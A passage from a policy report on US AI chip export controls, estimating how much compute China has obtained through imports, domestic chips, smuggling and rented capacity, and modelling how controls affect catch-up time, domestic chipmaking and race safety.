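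Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped. Call the gap G, and its size on the day the leader stops G₀. From then on the gap shrinks each month by

a + δG

Solving that equation for the gap after t months gives

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower has caught up when this reaches zero, which happens after

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀/a

The term u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, on the day the leader stops. If u is 4, the follower gets four times as much from diffusion as from its own research.

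Catching up takes longer than the lag suggests. Suppose the gap is 100 points and the follower is six months behind a leader it has been keeping pace with, so it advances by nearly 17 points a month. About 13 of those points come from diffusion and between 3 and 4 from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower slows down as the gap narrows, because there is less left to copy. After six months, when it would have drawn level at its original speed, it still has about 31 points to go and is moving at less than half that speed. It needs another six months to finish, relying more and more on its own research.

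Gan's example assumes a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, both taken from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. That forecasting group judged in August 2026 that China was four to eight months behind and would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. From these two figures, the model implies that diffusion supplies about four-fifths of the follower's progress, or 81 percent in the full version, where compute grows and AI speeds up research.

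Gan then changes the follower's circumstances one at a time. Two changes to the follower's own research represent hardware restrictions, and a cut in diffusion represents better protection of algorithms.

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time | Risk of catastrophe if the leader pauses for as long as it can |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% |
| Growth of its research capacity halved | 13.3 months | 24% |
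| Speed of its own research cut by 25% | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months | 18% |

The months in the table are easier to defend than the percentages. The last column assumes that the leader spends its whole catch-up time studying safety, with work on capabilities halted. Without a pause, Gan's scenario has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure derived from another judgment by the AI Futures Project. The percentages also assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes developing AI. If the follower's AI remains dangerous afterward, the risk with the longest pause is 94 percent.

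The hardware rows look discouraging at first for supporters of chip controls. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity gains the leader less than six weeks. One reason is that slower growth needs time to add up, and the follower catches up in about a year. Another is that the follower in Gan's scenario does little research of its own. At the same date and level of capability, its research would run at 13 percent of the leader's speed. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the leader could match that speed with 1.7 percent of its own compute. The square root also means that the United States would have to take away about 44 percent of the follower's compute to slow its research by 25 percent, which would gain a month and a half.

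In another of Gan's scenarios, however, the follower starts six months behind with as much compute as the leader and catches up in 4.4 months without any diffusion. Some diffusion would shorten that time. This scenario raises the follower's compute almost 60-fold, from 1.7 percent of the leader's to parity, while the hardware cuts in the table are all less than half.

Between those extremes, catch-up time depends mostly on the proportional change in the follower's compute. In the simple version of the model, with the same lag and diffusion, quadrupling that compute shortens the catch-up from 12 months to about 8, and cutting it to a quarter lengthens it to about 16. Gan's table is little evidence of what the controls have been worth since 2022, because a follower with this little compute already resembles one under controls. It does bear on whether to tighten them. Another modest tightening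 would lengthen the catch-up by weeks, while large chip sales to the follower would shorten it by months.

The diffusion row has the largest effect in the table, but it is a cut of one-half and the research row is a cut of one-quarter, so the table does not show that guarding algorithms is better than restricting chips. Gan proves that small cuts of equal proportion have equal effects when catch-up time is twice the lag. In that case, reducing either the follower's own research or diffusion by 10 percent adds about 0.6 months. The balance shifts with the size of the lag, which nobody knows exactly. If China is four months behind and would still need a year to catch up, it must depend heavily on diffusion, and a cut in diffusion gains twice as much as the same cut in research. If it is eight months behind, the cut in research gains twice as much.

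In the model, the leader can also slow down without falling behind, as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, because diffusion disappears when there is no gap. In Gan's scenario, the leader needs to put only about 0.85 percent of its compute into capability research to keep that pace, compared with 50 percent at full speed. The margin for error would be tiny, since the follower would be level by the end. The minimum share of compute also rises in proportion to the follower's compute, so selling the follower four times as many chips would roughly quadruple it.

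Gan calls the calibration illustrative. He derives the diffusion share from assumed targets rather than measuring it, and the model leaves out what the interventions would cost and whether a government could carry them out. For chip controls, the most serious limit is that compute grows on a fixed path whatever the two countries do. The model therefore omits the ways a government can respond to losing access to foreign chips, such as paying for factories, ordering companies to buy domestic products and recruiting engineers abroad.

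### When the rival builds its own chips

Suppose that without controls China would import 100 units of compute in the first year and make 4 itself, and that both amounts would double every year. With controls, it imports 20 units through leakage and permitted sales. That amount also doubles yearly, but domestic output now grows by a factor of h, which may be larger than 2 because Chinese chipmakers have the home market almost to themselves. Annual supply after t years is then

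- without controls: 104 × 2^t
- with controls: 20 × 2^t + 4 × h^t

The two are equal when 84 × 2^t = 4 × h^t, or (h/2)^t = 21. After this break-even date, the control increases the rival's yearly supply of compute instead of reducing it.

| Yearly growth of domestic output under controls (h) | Annual supply breaks even after | Cumulative supply breaks even after |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times | 32 years | 33 years |
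| 3 times | 7.5 years | 8.6 years |
| 4 times | 4.4 years | 5.4 years |

The rival's cumulative chip supply breaks even later than its annual supply because it must first make up for the years of shortage. Its usable compute breaks even somewhere between the two, since old chips wear out or become too expensive to run.

A fairly small change in h determines whether the control succeeds. After ten years, a rival has 29 percent of the compute it would have had without controls if its output grew by a factor of 2.2, and 240 percent if it grew by a factor of 3. The two cases are hard to tell apart in the early years. After three years the figures are about 25 percent and 32 percent, and an official looking only at those could call the control a success in both cases.

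The starting size of the domestic industry also matters. If China made 20 units in the first year instead of 4, it would break even after 4 years at h = 3. A control is therefore safest when the rival's industry is very small. The assumption of 4 units is not wildly pessimistic about China. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, using aggressive assumptions about Huawei's production, put Huawei's output at 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026, although Nvidia's total includes chips for the whole world.

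The effect of the control depends on whether break-even comes before or after AI becomes decisive, meaning powerful enough that whoever is ahead gains a lasting advantage. If AI becomes decisive before break-even, the rival is short of compute when it matters most. If AI becomes decisive long after break-even, the control has helped the rival prepare. Measured from the first rule in October 2022, annual supply would break even in early 2027 at h = 4, in spring 2030 at h = 3 and in the 2050s at h = 2.2. In August 2026 members of the AI Futures Project gave median dates from 2027 to 2030 for AI that fully automates software engineering, and in November the group moved its forecasts earlier. On those forecasts, Chinese output that tripled each year would break even too late, while output that quadrupled might not. On Nathan Lambert's forecast of 2030 or slightly later, even tripling could be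 enough. The same date for powerful AI can therefore support either Amodei or his critics, depending on h.

Only growth that the control causes should count against it. If Beijing would have tripled domestic output every year anyway, as FDD's account of its earlier industrial plans suggests it might have tried to, China ends up with a large chip industry in both cases and the control has only kept out imports. Tool controls affect h directly. If they keep domestic output from growing faster than it would have with open trade, there is no break-even date. In these terms, Thompson's complaint that the United States had limited chips while leaving tools too freely available means that it had chosen a high h.

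People disagree about whether h responds to controls at all. Astral Codex Ten considers the argument that chip self-sufficiency is perhaps China's fifth priority, and that a large enough American lead would make it the first. The essay rejects the conclusion that the United States should keep its lead small and, like FDD, expects China to develop its own chips whether or not it can buy American ones. A Hoover Institution comparison of Soviet and Chinese experience argues that innovation in a targeted country depends more on how that country organizes its economy than on what it can import, which would also leave h close to its old value. *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, by Ma, Wang and Zhu, goes further. In its model, estimated from data on trade and patent citations, American export controls slow Chinese technological progress because less knowledge reaches China through trade. They also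 slow American progress, because American companies do less research when they sell less. The model covers whole economies, so it may miss the effects of heavy government spending on one industry. It gives some support to Huang's claim that Chinese revenue makes American companies stronger.

The example's simplifications favor both sides. It treats a unit of Chinese compute as equal to an American one, and it assumes that output can triple for a decade without shortages of tools, memory or customers. Both assumptions make break-even come too soon. It also assumes that without controls Chinese companies would not cut back on foreign chips. If Beijing had made them switch to domestic chips anyway, the control would have kept less compute from China than the example suggests.

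A government can lift a control more easily than it can undo the domestic production the control prompted. At h = 3, domestic output after five years is 972 units, compared with 128 without controls. If the United States then allowed imports to return to their old path, and China kept buying, China would have about a quarter more compute that year than if there had never been a control. Relaxing a control halfway through, or switching it on and off as officials did with the H20, can therefore be worse than keeping it steady or never imposing it.

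### What a wider gap does to safety

This report has so far treated a longer lead as good for the leader. Older models of technology races also cover how the size of the lead affects everyone's safety, since a developer that feels pursued may take risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses a level of care from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its level of care. The team with the highest score wins, and the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster equals its level of care. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures the enmity between them.

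Suppose both teams know that the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by Δ. If the leader chooses care s, the follower can win only by cutting its own care to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore has no reason to cut its care as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader can take that much care without being overtaken. With an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, the leader chooses care of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If a control doubles the gap to 0.4, care rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent. But if the control also doubles enmity to 1, care stays at 0.4 and the chance of disaster remains 60 percent.

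Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to the race, so the better team usually wins but not always. They also find that rivals who know they are far apart compete less, and that rivals who know they are close cut back sharply on safety. Races are usually most dangerous when a small lead almost guarantees victory, which is roughly how Amodei describes the race to powerful AI. One of their historical cases is the launch of Sputnik in 1957, when the United States learned that the Soviet Union was ahead and hurried a satellite program it had given low priority.

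These results support handicapping a rival that is close behind, but they do not hold for every pair of rivals. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of when countries deploy a risky technology, the result depends on how hostile the two sides are. Moderately hostile laggards wait until they have caught up before using the technology. Highly hostile ones may gamble on it while still behind. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the finding, a wider gap between such enemies therefore means more risk. A control that speeds up indigenization could also lead back to a close race after a few years, because the gap narrows after the break-even date for domestic output. Any hostility the control caused may remain.

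## How much computing power the controls have kept from China

The United States probably has about seven times as much AI compute as China, rather than the ten times assumed in most of the last section's examples. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines customs records with data on Chinese production and finds that about 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The analyst Dan Wang also gives a ratio of roughly seven in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

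The controls did not cause all of that gap. Chinese companies spend much less than American ones, and a lot of restricted compute has reached them anyway.

### What China has

Epoch AI also published a lower figure in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and that their share had been falling. This figure covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland customers bought openly, but not smuggled chips or those made by Huawei's smaller Chinese competitors. The customs method counts chips by where they arrive, and it can include some smuggled ones, because selling them is legal inside China and importers have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs. On Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips would add about 3 percentage points to the lower figure. Chips from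 the smaller Chinese companies would add about 1 more, and together these additions close most of the gap between the two figures. Neither figure includes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, adds up the AI chips that Chinese companies get by every route, using sales data for some routes and simulations for others.

| Route | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
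|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14 percent of the 20 million H100e that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. A second ChinaTalk article estimated the compute needed to train and run China's models and arrived at almost the same number. The agreement is encouraging, though ChinaTalk is confident of its total only to within a factor of ten. A Chinese government speech, which a reader pointed out to ChinaTalk, put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics usually do, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, which roughly matches the 1.8 million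 in the first three rows of the table, the ones that cover chips inside China.

For scale, Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

National totals are a poor guide to how many chips a developer can use together. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) addresses this by examining one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye bought satellite images, counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, and worked out how much power the equipment inside could use. They excluded one zone because it had too little cooling for AI servers. To decide whether a building was running, they looked for water vapor above the cooling towers and colored smears left by moving fan blades. They then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's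 chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Horinger data center in China has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (H100e), with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. It projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028. Only two of the other Chinese sites it reviewed seem likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Horinger has 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. Colossus 2 has more than a third as much compute as ChinaTalk counts for all of China's companies together.

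Horinger is still about 40 times the size of the cluster DeepSeek used to train V3. These numbers are consistent with both Huang's claim that China has enough chips to build dangerous models and Amodei's claim that it lacks the millions of chips needed to compete at the frontier.

### Legal sales and TSMC's dies

Most of the chips that China imported legally were designed to stay within the controls' limits. Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s and 121,000 A800s in the year before BIS restricted them. From 2024 until April 2025 they bought about 1.5 million H20s. Because an H20 has much less processing power than an H100, ChinaTalk counts those H20s as equivalent to only 224,000 H100s.

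The H20 sales show roughly how much the restriction raised the price of computing power for Chinese buyers. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about $80,000 per H100e. In two of the smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists, the manufacturer's price for an H100 was $25,000. At that price, the same money would have bought about 720,000 H100s. The controls therefore reduced the computing power these buyers got for training by more than two-thirds. The reduction was much smaller for running models, where the H20 may even be better than an H100, according to ChinaTalk.

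Demand for H20s continued after the April 2025 ban. The Institute for Progress (IFP) described a pending order that year for over 1.3 million more, worth more than $16 billion. Washington lifted the ban in July, but Beijing then restricted H20 imports. By October, the US government had approved only limited quantities, according to IFP's *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025). Part of China's shortage since mid-2025 is therefore due to Beijing's own restrictions rather than US controls.

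ChinaTalk left the H200 out of its count in the spring of 2026, months after BIS had eased the rules, because nobody had confirmed the Chinese orders and regulators seemed to be holding them up.

Some of the chips in the "Chinese-designed" row are also a form of leakage. Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in 2025, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies for front companies that passed them to Huawei. A die is the silicon that does the computing; the Ascend 910B has one and the 910C has two. ChinaTalk's count includes 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs, which would need 1.9 million dies. SMIC also makes Ascend dies, so it is unclear which of these chips contain TSMC's. But TSMC made enough to supply nearly every Ascend in the count, so treating the 904,000 H100e as the output of Chinese factories overstates what those factories can produce.

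### How much has been smuggled

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all the compute in the country. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would provide most of it.

Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. The first starts from the chips that left legitimate supply chains. Indictments and press investigations describe nearly 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips. Epoch AI assumed that investigators had found about a quarter of the trade, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, and scaled the figure up to a median of 530,000. The second starts from the black market in China, where reporters have counted dozens of sellers and asked some of them how much they handle. Multiplying sellers by volume, and adding an allowance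 for buyers who deal directly, gives 700,000.

Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the documented chips. In the larger case, US prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, although the indictment explicitly says only that $510 million worth reached China. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centers. The other 50,000 or so may not all be in China, and neither case is proven. A single new case can also change the estimates substantially. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when the Supermicro charges became public.

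ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 falls well inside Epoch AI's range, but the two estimates are not independent. Both draw on an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, which estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips into China in 2024.

In September 2026 Epoch AI reported a gap in trade statistics for 2024 and 2025: China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference were chips with the same mix and prices as in the Supermicro case, it would come to about 180,000 H100e. This estimate covers only one of several routes, so it is consistent with Epoch AI's total but doesn't confirm it.

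The highest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), which says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, so that much power would run over a million of them, and newer chips do more computation per watt. The figure is higher than Epoch AI's partly because Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025.

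Much of the data behind the 1.5 gigawatts is private, but Nanos and colleagues set out some public evidence. China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending. The gap alone doesn't show smuggling, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was shipped, so an ordinary server that travels through Malaysia produces the same mismatch. Prices are better evidence. Servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026 cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, far more than ordinary ones. They are unlikely to be licensed H200s, because BIS eased its review only for exports from the United States. Nanos and colleagues put the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. If that is right, smugglers brought in about as much compute in 2026 as Epoch AI thinks they did in all the years before.

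### Compute rented abroad

Rented computing power is the largest entry in ChinaTalk's table and the least certain. ChinaTalk started with the data centers that Chinese companies are known to use, mainly a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, then applied a multiplier to account for those nobody has found. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper end reflects how much capacity American cloud companies have left after serving American AI developers. It is hardly a forecast, since those companies don't publish how much of that capacity goes to Chinese customers.

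Chinese developers can probably use this compute for large training runs, though ChinaTalk doubts it because the data centers are so far away. Training requires fast links between the chips, but a delay of a fraction of a second between Johor and Beijing hardly matters. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were already training models in Southeast Asia (cited in 황 2026, *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*). Chinese rules on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle, as one of ChinaTalk's readers suggested.

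The difference between renting chips and smuggling them matters for policy because owners can cut off a customer who rents their chips, but a chip smuggled into China cannot be taken back.

### What China would have had without the controls

Nobody can observe how much computing power the controls have kept from China, but spending gives a rough idea. Pinsker Centre's *The U.S. Can Win the AI Race* cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that Chinese cloud companies would increase their capital spending by 65 percent in 2025, to $70 billion. That implies about $42 billion in 2024. If half of the money in those two years had gone on unrestricted chips at $25,000 per H100e, it would have bought 2.2 million H100e. China actually added about 1.6 to 1.8 million in the same period, from permitted imports, smuggling and its own chipmakers.

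Without the controls, then, Chinese companies with the same budgets would have had only 25 to 40 percent more compute at home. In the slower race described in the last section, where effective compute grows fourfold a year, that deficit would put them two or three months behind.

Without the controls, however, the budgets would probably have been larger. DeepSeek's founder said that his problem was chips, not money, and companies that were ready to spend $16 billion on the H20 would presumably have spent more on something better. Better chips might also have attracted more customers, whose revenue would have helped pay for them. If spending had been twice as high, China would have added about 4.5 million H100e, and the controls would have set it back eight or nine months instead.

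Even with free trade, China would very likely have much less compute than the United States, because its companies have less money to spend. Alibaba plans to invest a little more than $53 billion over three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

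The same limits apply to warnings about the H200. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million of them in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That would also exceed everything in ChinaTalk's count, including rented chips. The H200 is far from obsolete, as IFP found that 18 of the 20 most powerful documented clusters in December 2025 used mainly chips of that generation. But three million is better read as an upper limit, because at $25,000 each the chips would cost $75 billion, more than the whole 2025 capital budget of China's cloud companies.

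These sums count every H100e as equally useful, which understates the loss, because Nvidia does not service smuggled chips and Huawei's chips may fall short of their rated speed. The sums also leave out about a million H100e of rented compute, which overstates the loss. Chinese companies rent some of that compute only because they could not buy the chips themselves, and renting has considerably reduced the effect of the controls.

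### The first weeks of the November 2026 rule

BIS now restricts rented chips too. By early December the rule had been in force for just over two weeks. Its 90-day transition period lets most existing rentals continue, so the early effects are on new projects.

The first effects were on shipments. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean press report that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. They add that Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver servers already on order, and that some data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

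Lenders have pulled back as well. Bloomberg found four loans, totaling $7.8 billion, that faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, though Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, notes that none had been reported canceled. Most of the money is a single $6.6 billion loan to Bridge Data Centres, owned by the investment firm Bain Capital. CFi.CN's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026) reports that lending to data centers in the region had grown from almost nothing to $49 billion in two years. It also reports that DayOne, ByteDance's largest data center supplier, has suspended plans to list shares in the United States. DayOne earned 69 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from one customer, which Reuters believes is ByteDance.

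Malaysia has the most to lose. It approved $92 billion of data center investment between 2021 and mid-2026, according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026). Shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian contractor, fell by as much as 19 percent on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). Both the rule and President Trump's November announcement that he wants to restrict American companies from building data centers overseas have worried investors.

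Reuters reported on November 12 that Chinese cloud companies and AI developers were trying to secure Nvidia capacity abroad ahead of the rule, so their rented compute may have risen just before it took effect. Whether it falls in 2027 depends on how many licenses BIS grants. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, points out that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data center. If BIS refused most applications and enforced the refusals, China could lose access to up to a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's count, which is more than it would lose on the same figures if all smuggling ended.

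## Whether computing power sets the pace of AI progress

How much a chip shortage harms a developer's models depends on what the developer would have done with the missing chips and on how far better methods can replace them, so halving its chips does not halve the quality of its models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, provided new evidence on both points in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay, he credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Yet Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

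Huang could cite the first part of this to support his position, and Amodei could cite the second. Both parts can be true because developers use most of their chips for work other than training the models they release.

### What developers use their chips for

An AI company divides its compute among four uses:

- Pretraining, in which a new model learns to predict text. This is one long run that occupies thousands of linked chips for weeks or months.
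- Reinforcement learning, in which the pretrained model attempts tasks such as coding problems and training strengthens whatever earned a high score.
- Experiments, in which researchers train many smaller models to find out which ideas deserve a place in a full-sized one.
- Running finished models, either for customers or as agents that work on long tasks, including the company's own research.

A training run of 10^26 operations is small by the standards of these companies. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If a developer gets 40 percent of that in practice, 32,000 H100s can finish the run in three months. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $140 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of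 its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of the year went on serving customers, so they do not account for most of the difference.

Kaplan's figure covers only most of the year's models. Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more, in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The figure does include reinforcement learning, as backslashN notes, so Anthropic has not simply moved the work to a later stage of training.

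Controls hinder the final training run least, because a developer short of chips can give that run priority and postpone everything else. The Horinger data center, with about 81,000 H100e, could perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks, or ten if its Huawei chips ran half as efficiently as assumed above. DeepSeek's V3 cluster would have needed nearly four years. The controls have therefore kept some Chinese companies, but not China as a whole, from carrying out a training run of this size.

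Until H20 sales stopped in April 2025, the controls probably interfered less with reinforcement learning than with pretraining. In reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time generating the model's attempts at a task, which is the same kind of work as answering a customer, and the H20 was good at that.

OpenAI's results show how valuable reinforcement learning was. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904. But 机器之心 reports that they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 has a better loss of 0.876 but scores only 137. OpenAI thus gained more from adding reinforcement learning to an old base model than from building a better base model without it. A Chinese company with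 a modest pretrained model and plenty of H20s could use the same method.

### Experiments and agents

A shortage of compute for experiments is harder to work around. Researchers can always think of more tests than their chips can run, and they have to repeat the promising ones at larger sizes, because a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a big one. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how the two inputs combine:

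speed of software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In Tadepalli's model, a laboratory with a tenth of the compute and the same researchers progresses at 35 percent of its former speed. Gan's assumption that progress scales with the square root of compute gives a similar 32 percent. To compensate by hiring, the laboratory in Tadepalli's model would need more than six times as much research labor, and good AI researchers are scarce too.

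Labor in this equation includes AI agents, which also run on chips. If agents did all the research, a laboratory with a tenth of the compute could run a tenth as many agents and experiments, so it would progress at a tenth of the speed instead of a third. Controls should therefore slow a rival's research more as AI does more of it. This strengthens Amodei's case for denying rivals chips if timelines are short, although the equation's exponents are modeling assumptions that nobody has measured well.

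AI may already be speeding up research at Anthropic. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded in November 2026 that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli replies that a company has a strong reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share to less than half. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders cannot check the most important fact here, which is how close the company is to running out of research compute.

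A compute shortage shows most directly when running finished models. Evaluators usually limit how much compute an agent may use on a task. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, found that agents solved harder tasks when it raised those limits. The frontier also appeared to move at a different speed. So if two countries have identical models, the one that can let its agents work for much longer has greater capabilities.

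American companies also run short of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* summarizes research from May 2026 suggesting that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply it. A Chinese company with fewer chips runs short sooner, and must choose between serving paying customers and running the experiments that lead to better models.

Overall, the controls limit experiments and large-scale use the most. They can leave a rival with one excellent model but too few chips to run it widely, and with slow progress toward the next one.

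### How fast algorithms improve

How much better methods can compensate depends on how fast they improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and placed every model on a single scale of capability. They then compared models of different sizes within each generation of Meta's Llama family, whose members share the same algorithms and data. That isolates the effect of compute. In their model

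C = k ln F + b

where C is capability, F is the number of operations used in training, k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k at 0.168. Among the best models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

By the same numbers, a model trained with a tenth of the compute and equally good algorithms scores 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39, points lower. The frontier rises by 0.55 points a year, so this loss equals about eight months of progress, or two-thirds of the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Algorithms supply a little more than half of the yearly gain. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* puts their share higher, at perhaps 60 to 80 percent.

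These figures are rough. The three Llama generations give quite different values of k, and the range for yearly efficiency gains runs from no improvement to a factor of 50. Ho and colleagues also assume that a better algorithm helps small and large models equally.

The compute needed to reach a given capability may fall faster for followers, because they aim at a level that somebody has already reached. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each capability level, it fitted a trend line to the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. In the median trend, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. An average that gives more weight to the levels the paper's author trusts most shows a fall of about 60-fold a year. The paper forecasts a fall of roughly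 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

The table uses these rates to estimate how long it would take before a developer with a fixed training budget, one-tenth of the leader's original budget, could reach the same level.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier work cited by MIRI, pretraining only, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 25 months |
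| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6-fold | 15 months |
| Ho and colleagues, models with the best algorithms | 9-fold | 13 months |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 7 months |

A few inefficient models could inflate the higher estimates. Suppose the first model to reach some level of performance used four times as much compute as it needed, and a competitor matched it a year later with a sixtieth of the compute the first model used. Better methods would then account for only a 15-fold improvement, and the remaining fourfold would come from avoiding the first company's waste. Epoch AI suspects that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient in this way. Companies may also tune small models to do well on popular benchmarks, which makes those models look closer to the leading ones than they are.

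A follower can save computing power as easily by avoiding the leader's waste as by using better algorithms, so the objection does little to reassure anyone worried about past leads. It matters more for predicting future leads, because if the leading models of 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, a follower has less waste to avoid and may find it harder to catch up with less computing power.

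The bigger weakness in the case against compute is that the benefit of better algorithms may itself depend on compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many innovations help large training runs more than small ones. A company limited to small runs then gains less from the same published idea. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) offers some indirect support. Patel and Han trained small models, using up to 10^19 operations, with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times more efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Combined, these gains average less than twofold a year, far below most estimates for large models. The gap could have other causes, since the experiment covered only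 pretraining and fairly easy tests. The result is also somewhat encouraging for followers, because the larger gain came from public data, which they can download without any chips.

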